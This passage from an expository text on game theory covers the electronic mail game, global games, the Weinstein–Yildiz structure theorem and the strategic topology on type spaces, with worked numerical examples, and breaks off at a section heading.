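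Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, concluded that coordination still fails with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. He argued that it may fail even when players choose whether to communicate. By contrast, Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, find that players with several channels may coordinate if the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated. Whether players coordinate therefore depends heavily on the details of how they communicate, and not just on how many orders of knowledge they have reached.

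### Changing the theory of play or the notion of closeness

In *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, Dulleck (2002) follows Morris in distinguishing two reactions to the paradox. One can keep the intuition that many orders of knowledge are close to common knowledge and look for a theory of play that agrees with it, or keep the theory of play and give up the intuition.

Dulleck chooses the first course and assumes that players do not carry out every step of the induction. For example, suppose neither player can distinguish ten messages from any larger number. A sender who has sent at least ten assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the receiver having received fewer than ten, so both can invest once their counts reach ten. This restores coordination but changes the players' types, because players who treat those counts as the same have different beliefs.

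Strzalecki instead limits how many steps of reasoning each player can perform, and assumes that all players think their opponents can perform fewer than they can themselves. A very able player who mostly expects less able opponents, who in turn expect even less able ones, ends up acting much as the least able would. Under fairly general conditions on these beliefs, some finite number of messages is enough for players of every ability to coordinate, even if a small fraction of players can reason without limit.

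Lederman attributes the players' failure to coordinate to the assumption of common certainty of rationality. In his model, with α = 0.1, one type of sender irrationally invests after sending a single message. A receiver who has received one message and gives this type probability 0.6 expects to gain about 0.37 by investing, so it is rational to invest. Other types can then rationally invest because they think they may be facing such a receiver. Lederman shows that players can be certain of each other's rationality up to any finite order and still coordinate. He compares common certainty of rationality to the assumption in physics that bodies have no size, which simplifies the calculations but sometimes gives the wrong answer.

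This is a plausible account of why real people invest, but it may also change their beliefs about payoffs. Harsanyi would probably have treated a sender who invests regardless as one with different payoffs, and so included this possibility in the uncertainty about θ. The players' belief hierarchies would then differ from those in the original game, starting at a low order.

The second reaction suits the study of types better, because it doesn't require a new theory of play to explain each surprising prediction. It gives weight to differences in beliefs far up the hierarchy. Every sender who knows that the state is good thinks the receiver is more likely than not a step behind. However many messages arrive, the good state never becomes even common p-belief, a weaker form of common certainty, for any p of one half or more. On this view, s₁₀₀₀ is no closer to s∞ than s₁ is, since investing falls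 short of being rationalizable by the same 0.58 for both.

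## Small changes in beliefs that select any rationalizable action

In the electronic mail game, staying out is the only rationalizable action for types close to common certainty of the good state. Other small changes in beliefs make investing the only rationalizable action. More generally, Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed that if the payoffs are uncertain enough and a type has several rationalizable actions, each of those actions is the only rationalizable one for some types arbitrarily close to it in the product topology. Their theorem generalises an earlier model in which players observe the payoffs with a small error.

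### Investing on a noisy signal

Two players each choose whether to invest. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 otherwise. When the players have common certainty of θ, investing is the only rationalizable action if θ is above 1, and staying out is the only one if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, each player wants to do whatever the other does, so both actions are rationalizable. At θ = 0.4, for example, each player gets 0.4 if both invest, but a player who invests alone loses 0.6.

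*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines a global game as one in which chance draws the payoffs from a class of games and each player observes the draw with some noise. To turn this game into one, suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 2, and each player's signal is equally likely to lie anywhere within a small distance w of θ, with independent errors. Away from the ends of the range, a player with signal x expects θ to be x on average, so the expected payoff from investing is x minus the probability that the other player stays out.

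The first round of deletion rules out investing for players with signals below 0, because they lose by investing whatever the other player does. A player whose signal is 0 thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be lower or higher. The other player then stays out with probability at least 1/2, so investing is worth at most −1/2. Players with signals slightly above 0 must therefore stay out too, and this in turn rules out investing at slightly higher signals. With w = 0.1, the first four rounds rule out investing for signals below 0, 0.107, 0.186 and 0.245. The cutoff cannot stop at any value c below 1/2, because a player with signal c would still expect at most c − 1/2 from investing, which is negative. Players with signals above 1 must invest, and the same argument lowers that cutoff from 1 to 1/2. So however small w is, players invest if their signals are above 1/2 and stay out if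 they are below it.

As w approaches zero, the belief hierarchy of a player with signal 0.4 converges at every order to common certainty that θ is 0.4. Both actions are rationalizable under that common certainty, but only staying out is rationalizable for every positive w, even though both players would gain by investing together.

Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions each, vanishing noise always selects the "risk-dominant" action. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this action is roughly the best response to a belief that the other player's actions are equally likely. Economists have since used global games to study problems such as currency attacks. If several outcomes are rationalizable, it is unclear whether a weaker economy makes an attack more likely, but a model with a single cutoff gives a definite answer.

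The cutoff of 1/2 depends on the form of the noise. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, adapt an example from Morris and Shin in which the players also see a public signal y. Given y, θ is normally distributed around y with variance w/√(2π), and each private signal adds an independent normal error with standard deviation w. As w shrinks, the private signals become far more accurate than the public one. The cutoff for investing nevertheless approaches the solution of

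x = Φ(√π · (x − y)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The solution is about 0.955 if y = 0 and about 0.045 if y = 1. A player whose private signal is 0.4 therefore stays out in the first case and invests in the second, even when w is tiny.

The public signal still matters because it affects what a player believes about the other's private signal. A player with a private signal of 0.4 and a public signal of 1 suspects that the private signal is slightly too low. The suspected error is very small, but so is the usual gap between the two players' private signals, so this player assigns a probability of about 0.86 to the other having seen a higher one. In both cases the hierarchies converge to common certainty that θ is 0.4, so small changes in beliefs can select either action.

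In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions, provided that players want to choose higher actions when others do. They found that the surviving outcome may depend on fine details of the noise.

### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz assume that there are finitely many actions and that the set of payoff states is "rich": for every action of every player, there is a state in which that action is strictly better than the player's other actions, whatever the other players do. In the investment game, investing is strictly dominant at θ = 1.5, and staying out is strictly dominant at θ = −0.5.

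Let t be a finite type and let a be any of its rationalizable actions. By the theorem, some sequence of finite types converges to t in the product topology, and a is the only rationalizable action for every type in the sequence. Each of these types has a neighbourhood in which a remains the only rationalizable action, since small enough changes in beliefs never make new actions rationalizable.

"Rationalizable" here means ICR, so an action that is unique in this sense is also the only one that IIR or equilibrium can select.

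The proof begins by breaking ties. In the guessing game, player 2 always gets 0, so L and R are equally good. Richness adds a state in which L is dominant for player 2 and another in which R is. Suppose player 2 has two types that both give θ and θ′ equal probabilities, but one gives a small probability r to the state where L is dominant and the other gives it to the state where R is. Each type then has only one best response. Suppose also that player 1 gives probability 1/2 to θ with the L-playing type and 1/2 to θ′ with the R-playing type, and that both types are certain that player 1 believes this. U then gives player 1 a payoff of 1, so it is player 1's only rationalizable action.

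If player 1 instead believes that θ occurs with the R-playing type and θ′ with the L-playing type, U yields 0 and D is the only rationalizable action. As r approaches zero, the difference between the beliefs of player 2's two types vanishes. Under either pairing, player 1's hierarchy then converges to common certainty that θ and θ′ are equally likely, where both U and D are rationalizable.

In general, Weinstein and Yildiz make a separate copy of each type for each of its rationalizable actions. The copy assigns a small probability to a state in which its action is dominant and otherwise keeps the beliefs that justified the action, so a best response that was tied with others becomes strictly best.

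The next step is a contagion argument, applied to the investment game with common certainty that θ is 0.4. Let d₀ be a type that is certain that θ is 1.5 and therefore must invest. Let d₁ be certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is d₀. Type d₁ expects to get 0.4 by investing, so it must invest too. Let d₂ be certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is d₁, and so on. The beliefs of dₖ match common certainty that θ is 0.4 up to order k, but investing is its only rationalizable action. Another sequence, which starts from a type that is certain that θ is −0.5, has the same limit, but every type in that sequence must stay out.

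The same method works for any action that is a strict best response to some forecast. Wherever the forecast has the other player choosing b, the new type expects an opponent whose only rationalizable action is b. This opponent has the same lower-order beliefs as the original one, so the new type's own lower-order beliefs do not change. But the new type must now make this forecast, and the action is its only best response. The construction can reproduce any forecast that ICR allows, because beliefs about the other player's type can vary with the state just as forecasts of actions can.

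No common prior can produce the beliefs of d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, but the theorem does not depend on the lack of a common prior. Lipman had shown that finite types from models with a common prior are dense. Such types therefore exist near each dₖ, and those close enough to it have the same unique action.

### Generic uniqueness

*Generic Uniqueness of Rationalizable Actions* (Yildiz 2004) showed that under richness, the types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense subset of the universal type space. The set is dense because finite types are dense and every finite type has types with a unique rationalizable action arbitrarily close to it. It is open because a unique rationalizable action stays unique after any small enough change to the type.

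We can picture the universal type space as divided into open regions, one for each combination of the players' actions, where players have more than one rationalizable action only on the boundaries. In the global game, the type with a signal of exactly 1/2 is on such a boundary, since players with slightly lower signals stay out and those with slightly higher signals invest. The type with common certainty that θ is 0.4 is also on a boundary, which is harder to see because the neighbouring types differ from it only in their high-order beliefs.

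The types with only one rationalizable action form an open and dense set, but such a set can still be small by other measures. Suppose we put an open interval around every fraction between 0 and 1, with lengths that add up to 0.01. Together the intervals are open and dense, yet they cover at most 1 per cent of the line from 0 to 1. Weinstein and Yildiz warn against reading the result as a count of types. The result also needs richness. It fails in a coordination game with only one payoff state, because the universal type space then contains one type for each player, and that type has several rationalizable actions.

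Yildiz's version of matching pennies shows that play can be hard to predict even when players have only one rationalizable action. One player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. The payoff state takes evenly spaced values, and at the lowest value each player has a dominant action. Each player thinks that their own signal is almost certainly right and that the other's is one step too low. A player with the second-lowest signal therefore expects the opponent to have the lowest signal, and so has one best response. The same reasoning determines the action at each higher signal in turn. The actions switch after every second step, so an observer has to know almost exactly which signal a player saw to predict the action.

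### What remains of equilibrium refinements

When a game has many equilibria, economists often use a refinement, a rule for discarding some of them. At θ = 0.4, a rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest payoffs predicts that both players invest, while risk dominance predicts that both stay out.

The structure theorem limits what such rules can achieve, because a small change in beliefs can overturn a prediction of either investing or staying out. Suppose a researcher can measure players' beliefs only up to some finite order and with a small error. If the researcher's rule predicts investing, the measurements are also consistent with a global game in which staying out is the only rationalizable action, so the same rule would predict staying out there. If the rule predicts staying out, the measurements are also consistent with a high public signal that makes investing the only rationalizable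 action.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a refinement's prediction is robust in this sense exactly when it holds for all rationalizable strategies, so a researcher could make any robust prediction without the refinement.

This argument assumes that the researcher has no idea which of the nearby types are likely. Suppose instead that the researcher considers three models equally likely: common certainty of the payoffs, an electronic mail game that makes staying out the only rationalizable action, and a reversed version that makes investing the only one. Suppose also that half of all messages are lost. After finding that a player is certain of the payoffs up to the tenth order, the researcher should give common certainty a probability of about 0.998. It is then reasonable to refine the prediction for that model.

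Weinstein and Yildiz accept this point and contrast their approach with one that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed in 1997, which considers only models in which the original payoffs have a high probability before players learn their types. Under that restriction, small changes can select the risk-dominant outcome in the investment game at θ = 0.4 but not joint investment. Kajii and Morris's approach is the better test when a random process really does generate the players' information and the researcher knows roughly how. The structure theorem is more relevant when the prior is only a device for describing the players' present beliefs, as Gul argued it often is.

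### Repeated games and bargaining

The original theorem does not cover games with several moves, because a plan for the whole game cannot be strictly dominant if it differs from another plan only in situations that never arise. *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2009) extends the theorem to games without a fixed end in which the distant future has little effect on payoffs, as when players discount later gains. For any rationalizable plan and any finite date, some nearby types have no other rationalizable way to play up to that date.

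These types may be very surprised by what happens. Consider a prisoner's dilemma played twice, where each player does better in a single round by defecting. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's first move. To make this the only rationalizable plan, Weinstein and Yildiz construct a type that is almost certain that the other player will defect first and then reward cooperation. The type also gives a small probability to payoffs that make cooperating best, in which case the other player cooperates from the start. If the other player cooperates in the first round, this type concludes that the payoffs are different and cooperates again. Two such players cooperate in both rounds, although each had thought this very unlikely.

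A stronger result holds for any Nash equilibrium: there are nearby types that must play their part in it and that expect its outcome with probability close to one. According to the "folk theorem", sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain in equilibrium almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. Weinstein and Yildiz show that for each of these payoff combinations, some nearby types have only one rationalizable way to play and expect approximately those payoffs from it. This holds even when the players have common certainty of the discount factor and of the fact that the same game repeats, so that only the payoffs in each round are uncertain.

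The theorem undermines a precise prediction about bargaining. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar until one accepts. If a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, the players agree immediately under the usual refinement of Nash equilibrium, and the first proposer gets about 53 cents. But every division at every date is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, in which the players neither make nor accept a reasonable offer at any other date. By the theorem, each of these outcomes is the only rationalizable one for some nearby types.

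### How many dominant actions does the theorem need?

The richness assumption can be hard to justify. In an auction, it requires states in which even absurd bids are dominant. Players who consider such states possible are no longer certain that everyone knows the rules or prefers to pay less. A critic could say that predictions are fragile in the theorem only because it allows for strange opponents.

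*On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (Penta, 2013) replaces richness with a step-by-step test. The test starts with the actions that are dominant in at least one state. It then repeatedly adds every action that is the unique best response to some forecast in which the other players use only actions already collected, until there are none left to add. The structure theorem holds for any rationalizable action in the final collection, as long as a forecast that uses only collected actions justifies it.

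The collection often contains every action. In one of Penta's examples, two people each propose an amount of a public good from 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and the authorities provide the average. Both want the average to be as close as possible to θ, which can take the same five values. Only the proposals 0 and 1 are ever dominant. But suppose a player is certain that θ is 1/2 and expects the other to propose 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The other's expected proposal is 3/4, so this player's unique best response is 1/4. Other probabilities make 1/2 or 3/4 the unique best response. Each of the five proposals is the only rationalizable one for some types close to common certainty that θ is 1/2, even though it seems natural for both players to propose 1/2 under that common certainty.

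The auction objection is also much weaker than before. Penta shows that even if the only dominant bids are ones that players already make in some equilibrium, each of a type's equilibrium bids is still the only rationalizable bid for some nearby type. Generic uniqueness can hold when each player has only two dominant actions, as in many global games, provided that in some state every action is the unique best response to some mixture of the other players' two dominant actions. Some restrictions on payoffs do preserve predictions, but a researcher has to check that the excluded actions do not return in a later step.

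### Doubting how far others reason

A different reply is to question the assumption that all players have beliefs of every order and common certainty of this. Heifetz and Kets had already found that both actions can be rationalizable in a global game when players may doubt others' depth of reasoning. Their 2018 paper, *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, shows that this multiplicity can survive further small changes in beliefs.

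In their example, θ in the investment game is either 2 or −1. For a player who gives probability p to θ = 2, the expected value of θ is 3p − 1, so either action can be a best response when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose p = 1/2 and the player's reasoning has depth 1, so it stops at beliefs about θ. Heifetz and Kets assume that such a player considers any behaviour by the other player possible. Both actions are then rationalizable and remain so if p changes slightly, and the player has no higher-order beliefs to change.

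The multiplicity now spreads as uniqueness did in the structure theorem. A player of depth 2 who has p = 1/2 and is certain of facing such an opponent can also justify both actions, and so can players of greater depth. The argument extends to players who reason without limit and are certain, up to any chosen finite order, that others do too. In the global game, both actions are robustly rationalizable for such players over a range of signals that approaches the whole interval from 0 to 1 as the noise vanishes. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result to cases where limited reasoning enters only at extremely high orders of belief.

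Heifetz and Kets construct models in which refinements are useful again, because every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by deviating) is robust. A researcher can predict joint investment because it gives higher payoffs, and small errors about the players' beliefs do not overturn the prediction. However, the prediction that both stay out is equally robust, so the researcher needs a reason other than robustness to choose between them.

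The result depends heavily on how the shallowest players think. Many models of experimental games assume instead that these players expect a randomly chosen action. With p = 0.55, investing would then be worth 0.15, so it would be the only best response and there would be no multiplicity to spread. The result leaves the structure theorem intact for types with common certainty of unlimited reasoning. Types with a unique rationalizable action still lie arbitrarily close to them, but types with robust multiplicity can now lie nearby too. Heifetz and Kets therefore give a researcher who doubts common certainty of unlimited reasoning a good reason not to treat uniqueness as typical.

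### Are these types really close?

All these results measure closeness by the product topology. Weinstein and Yildiz defend this choice by arguing that if a researcher can measure only finitely many orders of belief, with some error, the types that remain possible form a neighbourhood in this topology. The topology also agrees with ordinary continuity in models like the global game, where a small change in the noise or in a signal changes beliefs only slightly at each order.

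But types that a researcher cannot tell apart may still differ in ways that matter greatly to the players. In the first global game, investing at a signal of 0.4 is rationalizable only with a tolerance of at least 0.1, because deletion with a tolerance of ε rules out investing only at signals below 1/2 − ε. The tolerance needed is the same however small the noise is, but it is zero when there is common certainty that θ is 0.4. So if close types must behave similarly in every game, the types in the global game do not approach common certainty as the noise shrinks. Generic uniqueness fails under this stricter notion of closeness, because whole neighbourhoods of types can have several rationalizable actions.

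## The strategic topology of Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris

In the electronic mail game, the senders' beliefs approach common certainty of the good state at every order, but their behaviour does not approach that of players with common certainty. In *Topologies on types*, Dekel and colleagues therefore define closeness through behaviour. In their "strategic topology", a sequence of types converges to a type t if, in every game, the degree to which each action is rationalizable for the types in the sequence converges to the degree to which it is rationalizable for t.

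Such a definition could easily be too strict. In the discrete topology, for instance, a sequence converges only if its terms eventually all equal the limit. Behaviour is then always continuous, but no type can approximate another. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris wanted a topology that keeps behaviour continuous and still lets finite types approximate all others.

### Which games, which behaviour, how similar

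Dekel and colleagues keep the payoff states and the players' beliefs fixed and vary the rest of the game, allowing any finite number of actions and any payoffs between −M and M for a fixed M. If θ is the amount of oil under a field, for example, the same two people, with their beliefs unchanged, might meet in an auction, bargain over a lease or bet on the result of a drilling test. Dekel and colleagues compare this to Savage's assumption that a person can rank every conceivable act, including acts that nobody will ever offer.

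Keeping a type fixed while changing the game conflicts with one interpretation of the universal type space, in which θ already includes the payoff functions and available actions, so a type's beliefs are partly beliefs about the game. But types and games are commonly separated in mechanism design, where someone chooses the rules for people whose private information is given. The separation is also needed to ask how the same type would behave in a different game.

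The strategic topology requires similar behaviour in every game, so two types can be far apart because of one game and still behave alike in the game a researcher cares about. For example, if the loss from a failed investment in the electronic mail game were 0.5 instead of 2, both actions would be rationalizable for every sender who knows that the state is good, just as they are under common certainty. A large strategic distance therefore means that some prediction may be fragile, but it doesn't show which one.

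Dekel and colleagues describe behaviour using interim correlated rationalizability (ICR), which depends only on the belief hierarchy and does not require a common prior. If they had used equilibrium or interim independent rationalizability (IIR), they would have had to decide how to treat redundant types. They could have counted every action that is IIR for some type with a given hierarchy in some type space. They note that this gives the same actions as ICR, and that the same is true for equilibrium.

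Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris measure similarity by the tolerance ε because a tiny shift in belief can abruptly change a player's best action, as in the Row and Column game. The loss from choosing another action changes only gradually.

### From tolerances to a distance

For a type t, a game G and an action a, define

h(t | a, G) = the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which a is ε-rationalizable for t in G.

The minimum exists because an action that survives at every tolerance above some level also survives at that level. The same tolerance applies to all players in every round of deletion, so h measures how much tolerance all players must be allowed before type t can justify action a.

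The distance between two types is

d(t, t′) = Σ βᵐ · sup |h(t | a, G) − h(t′ | a, G)|,

where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, the sum runs over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and "sup" means the least upper bound of the gap over all actions and all games in which each player has m actions. Since payoffs lie between −M and M, no action ever needs a tolerance above 2M, so the sum is finite.

Games with more actions have less weight. Dekel and colleagues could have taken the largest gap over all games, but they considered this too strong. In applications with very many actions, such as bids in an auction, similar actions usually have similar payoffs, but their definition allows any payoffs within the bound.

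In the electronic mail game, h for investing is 2 for the sender s₀, who knows that the state is bad. It is (1 + α)/(2 − α) for every later sender s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and 0 for s∞, who has common certainty of the good state. This game has two actions for each player, so if M is at least 2,

d(sₙ, s∞) ≥ β²(1 + α)/(2 − α)

for every n ≥ 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 1/2, the distance is at least 0.14, however many messages the players exchange. The product distance between s₁₀ and s∞, by contrast, is at most two millionths.

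### Jumps up and jumps down

Dekel and colleagues split convergence into two conditions. A sequence tₙ has the upper convergence property at t if, for every game and action, there are numbers εₙ that shrink to zero such that

h(t | a, G) ≤ h(tₙ | a, G) + εₙ.

It has the lower convergence property if

h(tₙ | a, G) ≤ h(t | a, G) + εₙ.

The upper property rules out an upward jump in the required tolerance at the limit, and the lower property rules out a downward jump. Together they are equivalent to convergence in d. In the electronic mail game, the tolerance for investing falls from 0.58 to 0 at the limit, so the senders satisfy the upper property but not the lower one.

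The upper property is equivalent to convergence in the product topology. An elimination at the limit depends on finitely many orders of belief, so it also applies to types that nearly match the limit at those orders. No similar argument works for the lower property. A forecast that justifies investing for s∞ has r∞ investing too. Adapting that forecast to s₁₀ would require that the nearby receivers r₉ and r₁₀ be able to invest, but they can't at tolerances below 0.58.

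Dekel and colleagues also prove that the lower property implies product convergence, which implies the upper property. The lower property alone is therefore enough for convergence in the strategic topology. To test a sequence, one need only check whether the actions that are rationalizable for the limit type become nearly rationalizable along the sequence.

For example, let cₙ be a type with common certainty that each player gives the good state probability 1 − 1/n. In the investment game, investing gives cₙ an expected payoff of 1 − 3/n if the other player invests, so it is rationalizable for every n ≥ 3. In any other game, consider an action that is rationalizable under common certainty of the good state, and suppose cₙ makes the forecast that justifies it in both states. The action is still optimal in the good state. In the bad state, which has probability 1/n, it falls short of any other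 action by at most 2M. The action is therefore rationalizable for cₙ with a tolerance of 2M/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So cₙ converges to s∞ in the strategic topology, even though cₙ is never certain of the state and every sender from s₁ onwards is.

Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, use an equivalent definition that avoids h. Types tₙ converge strategically to t if, in every game, an action is rationalizable for t if and only if, for every positive ε, it is ε-rationalizable for tₙ once n is large enough. They add that replacing "ε-rationalizable" with "rationalizable" would give the discrete topology. Suppose a bet wins 0.35 in state θ and loses 0.65 otherwise. Accepting is as good as declining when θ has probability 0.65, but at any lower probability accepting is irrational.

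The strategic and product topologies differ at ordinary types as well as unusual ones. Ely and Pęski (2011), in *Critical Types*, call a type critical if the actions rationalizable for it are sensitive to assumptions about arbitrarily high orders of belief. They find that every type in the type spaces researchers commonly use is critical.

### A game of reporting beliefs

To show that similar behaviour implies similar beliefs at each order, Dekel and colleagues construct a game in which players report their beliefs and get paid for accuracy. Each player first reports a probability a(θ) for every payoff state. If the true state is θ, this report earns

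2a(θ) − Σ a(θ′)²,

where the sum runs over all states θ′. This is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that a player maximises the expected payoff only by reporting truthfully. With two states, a player who believes that θ = 1 has probability p but reports q loses 2(p − q)² on average. In the earlier example of optimists and pessimists, who give θ = 1 probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an optimist who files a pessimist's report loses 0.72.

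Each player's second report gives probabilities for every combination of θ and the other player's first report, and the same rule determines the payoff. The third report covers θ and the other player's first two reports, and so on up to order k. The first report's payoff does not depend on what the other player does, so one round of deletion removes inaccurate first reports. A player who expects accurate first reports should then give their second-order belief as their second report, and each further round of deletion removes inaccurate versions of the next report.

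Consider an optimist and another player who also gives θ = 1 probability 0.8 but treats θ and the other player's belief as independent. Their first reports are the same. Their second reports are:

| | Optimist | Player who assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| **θ = 1, other reports 0.8** | 0.64 | 0.544 |
| **θ = 1, other reports 0.2** | 0.16 | 0.256 |
| **θ = 0, other reports 0.8** | 0.04 | 0.136 |
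| **θ = 0, other reports 0.2** | 0.16 | 0.064 |

Either player loses the sum of the squared differences, about 0.037, by filing the wrong report. Each report is therefore rationalizable for one player and rationalizable for the other only with a positive tolerance.

Games in the strategic topology must have finitely many actions, so Dekel and colleagues restrict the reports to a grid of probabilities. A player whose belief falls between grid points reports the nearest one. With a fine enough grid, any two types whose kth-order beliefs differ by more than a given amount each lose at least a fixed positive amount by making the other's report. If a sequence of types fails to converge at order k, one report therefore requires too much tolerance for types along the sequence and another requires too much for the limit type, so both the upper and the lower property fail. The same game shows that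 d is zero only for types with the same hierarchy.

Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues point out in *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) that, as k rises, the number of actions in this game grows without bound and the guaranteed loss shrinks to zero. The game therefore shows that beliefs converge at each order, but not that they converge at the same rate at all orders.

### Approximating every type by finite types

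The main result of *Topologies on types* is that finite types are dense in the strategic topology. Mertens and Zamir had proved this for the product topology, but their theorem did little to justify using finite models, since types that are close in that topology can behave very differently.

The earlier layered construction for the product topology no longer works. It copies a type's beliefs up to some order and ends every chain of beliefs with a dummy who is certain of a particular state. Suppose we copy s∞ with dummies who are certain that the state is bad. A dummy would lose 2 by investing. A type that is certain that the state is good and that the other player is a dummy would also lose 2, and so would the type above it. However many layers we add, investing requires a tolerance of 2 for the copy but 0 for s∞.

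Dekel and colleagues instead group types by how they behave. They fix the number of actions, m, and choose a finite grid of games to represent all games with m actions. Changing each payoff by at most D changes each value of h by at most 2D, so a fine enough grid gives nearly the right value of h for every game with m actions. With two actions for each player, two payoff states and payoffs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the grid contains more than 10²¹ games, because each game consists of 16 numbers with 21 possible values each.

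They then describe each type by a list of its values of h, one for each action in each game on the grid, rounded up to a multiple of a small number δ. Only finitely many lists are possible, and each list that occurs becomes a new type. To define the new type's beliefs, they pick any original type with that list. The new type assigns to each pair of θ and an opponent's list the probability that the chosen type assigns to θ and the opponent's type having that list.

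Suppose an action is ε-rationalizable for an original type in a game on the grid, where ε is a multiple of δ. The type chosen to represent the original type's list has the same list, so the action is ε-rationalizable for it too, and it has a forecast that justifies the action. Opponents with the same list have the same ε-rationalizable actions in this game, so we can combine the choices forecast for them into a forecast for the single new type that replaces them. Payoffs depend only on the actions and θ, so the action is still an ε-best response. The new type therefore needs at most δ more tolerance than the original for any action in any game on the grid.

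This shows only that the new type can do roughly everything the original could, and it may be able to do more. For example, suppose the grid contains only the investment game. All the senders from s₁ onwards have the same list, since each needs a tolerance of 0.58 to invest and none to stay out. All the receivers from r₀ onwards also have the same list. If we choose s₁ and r₁ to represent the two groups, the new sender and receiver are certain that the state is good and that they face each other. They therefore have common certainty of the good state and can invest with no tolerance.

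The theorem on lower convergence resolves this problem by showing that the lower property is enough for strategic convergence. The new types have this property at the original type as m grows, δ shrinks and the grid becomes finer. The larger grids contain games close to the ones in which players report their beliefs, and these games separate types such as r₀ and r₁ that the investment game alone does not distinguish.

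The electronic mail game allows a much simpler approximation by finite types. Every sender type from s₀ onwards is infinite, because each thinks the receiver may be a type that thinks the sender may be a later type, and so on. Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper describes players who treat n messages as if they established common certainty of the good state. Players with fewer messages have the same beliefs as before, except that they know the exchange effectively ends at n. Each player then has only n + 1 types. As n grows, the finite model's type for a sender who has sent one message converges strategically to s₁.

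The reason is that any one game has finitely many possible sets of surviving actions, so beyond some number of messages, each set that still occurs does so infinitely often. The senders converge to s∞ in the product topology, so any action that survives for infinitely many of them also survives for s∞, and the same holds for the receivers. So when n is large enough, ending the exchange with common certainty never removes an action that a player's forecast relied on. Every action that was rationalizable for s₁ remains rationalizable, which gives the lower property. In the investment game, the players who reach n messages can invest, but the deletion still starts from s₀ and rules out investing for everyone with fewer than n messages.

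### How much support this gives to finite models

Chen and colleagues (2010) note that Dekel and colleagues' proof gives a slightly stronger result, that a countable set of finite types is already dense. For any type, any number of actions and any positive margin of error, some finite model therefore gives the same tolerances, within that margin, in all games with that many actions. More actions may require a larger model, and density fails if the approximation has to be equally good in all games at once.

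The finite types are dense but topologically small. They are of "first category", meaning that they are a countable union of closed sets without interior. For each n, the types that belong to belief-closed subsets with at most n types for each player form a closed set, and the union of these sets over all n is the set of finite types. None of these sets has an interior, because there are infinite types arbitrarily close to every finite type. One can construct such infinite types by giving each player an extra signal with infinitely many possible values, each of which changes the player's beliefs very slightly. The fractions are also dense and of first category in the real line, since there are countably many of them and each one on its own is a closed set without interior.

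This notion of size has little bearing on whether finite models are useful, and Dekel and colleagues say that its strategic importance is not obvious. The complexity of the approximating types matters more. The proof uses one type for each list of rounded tolerances over a huge collection of games, whereas a typical application uses two or three types. The theorem shows that finite models can in principle represent any behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that a particular small model does.

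Similarly, what holds for almost all finite models need not hold for almost all types. If we choose the probabilities in a finite model at random, two types of the same player will almost never have exactly the same belief about θ, so a player's belief about θ determines the player's whole hierarchy. In the universal type space, however, a single belief about θ is compatible with a vast range of higher-order beliefs. Dekel and colleagues warn that results for "generic" finite models of this kind need not be close to the results for general type spaces.

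### A trade that no common prior supports

The finite types in the proof need not come from a common prior, and Dekel and colleagues use a game to show that finite common-prior types are not dense in the strategic topology. Two players each say yes or no to a trade, and the state is L or R. A player who says no gets 0. If both say yes, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −2 in state L, and these payoffs are swapped in state R. A player who says yes alone gets −2.

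Suppose player 1 is certain of L, player 2 is certain of R, and there is common certainty of this disagreement. Each can expect the other to say yes, and so expect to gain 1 by saying yes too. Saying yes is therefore rationalizable for both with zero tolerance.

Now suppose the players have a common prior, and consider the types for which yes is 1/4-rationalizable. If player 1 has such a type, saying yes can gain 1 only if the state is L and player 2 also has such a type, and otherwise loses 2. If player 1 gives that case probability p, yes is worth at most p − 2(1 − p), which is at least −1/4 only if p is at least 7/12. By the same reasoning, if player 2 has such a type, player 2 must give probability at least 7/12 to the state being R and player 1 having such a type.

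Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of types of players 1 and 2 that can say yes, and let μ be the common prior. Averaging over the types in each set gives

μ(L, A₁ and A₂) ≥ (7/12) μ(A₁) and μ(R, A₁ and A₂) ≥ (7/12) μ(A₂).

L and R cannot both hold, so adding the two inequalities shows that the probability that both players have types that can say yes is at least (7/12)(μ(A₁) + μ(A₂)). But that probability cannot exceed either μ(A₁) or μ(A₂), so it is at most half their sum. A₁ and A₂ must therefore both have probability zero. In a finite model with a common prior, every type has positive probability, so no type can say yes.

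The same argument works for any tolerance below 1/2, so h for saying yes is at least 1/2 for every finite common-prior type. For the players who disagree, it is 0. The distance between a finite common-prior type and a disagreeing type is therefore at least β²/2, so no sequence of finite common-prior types converges to the disagreeing types.

In the earlier betting game, ICR allowed both players to bet because each could forecast that the other would bet only in the state where the other would lose. Such a forecast doesn't help in the trade game, because the penalty for saying yes alone means that player 1 loses 2 in state R whether or not player 2 says yes.

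### Lipman's imitation of disagreement

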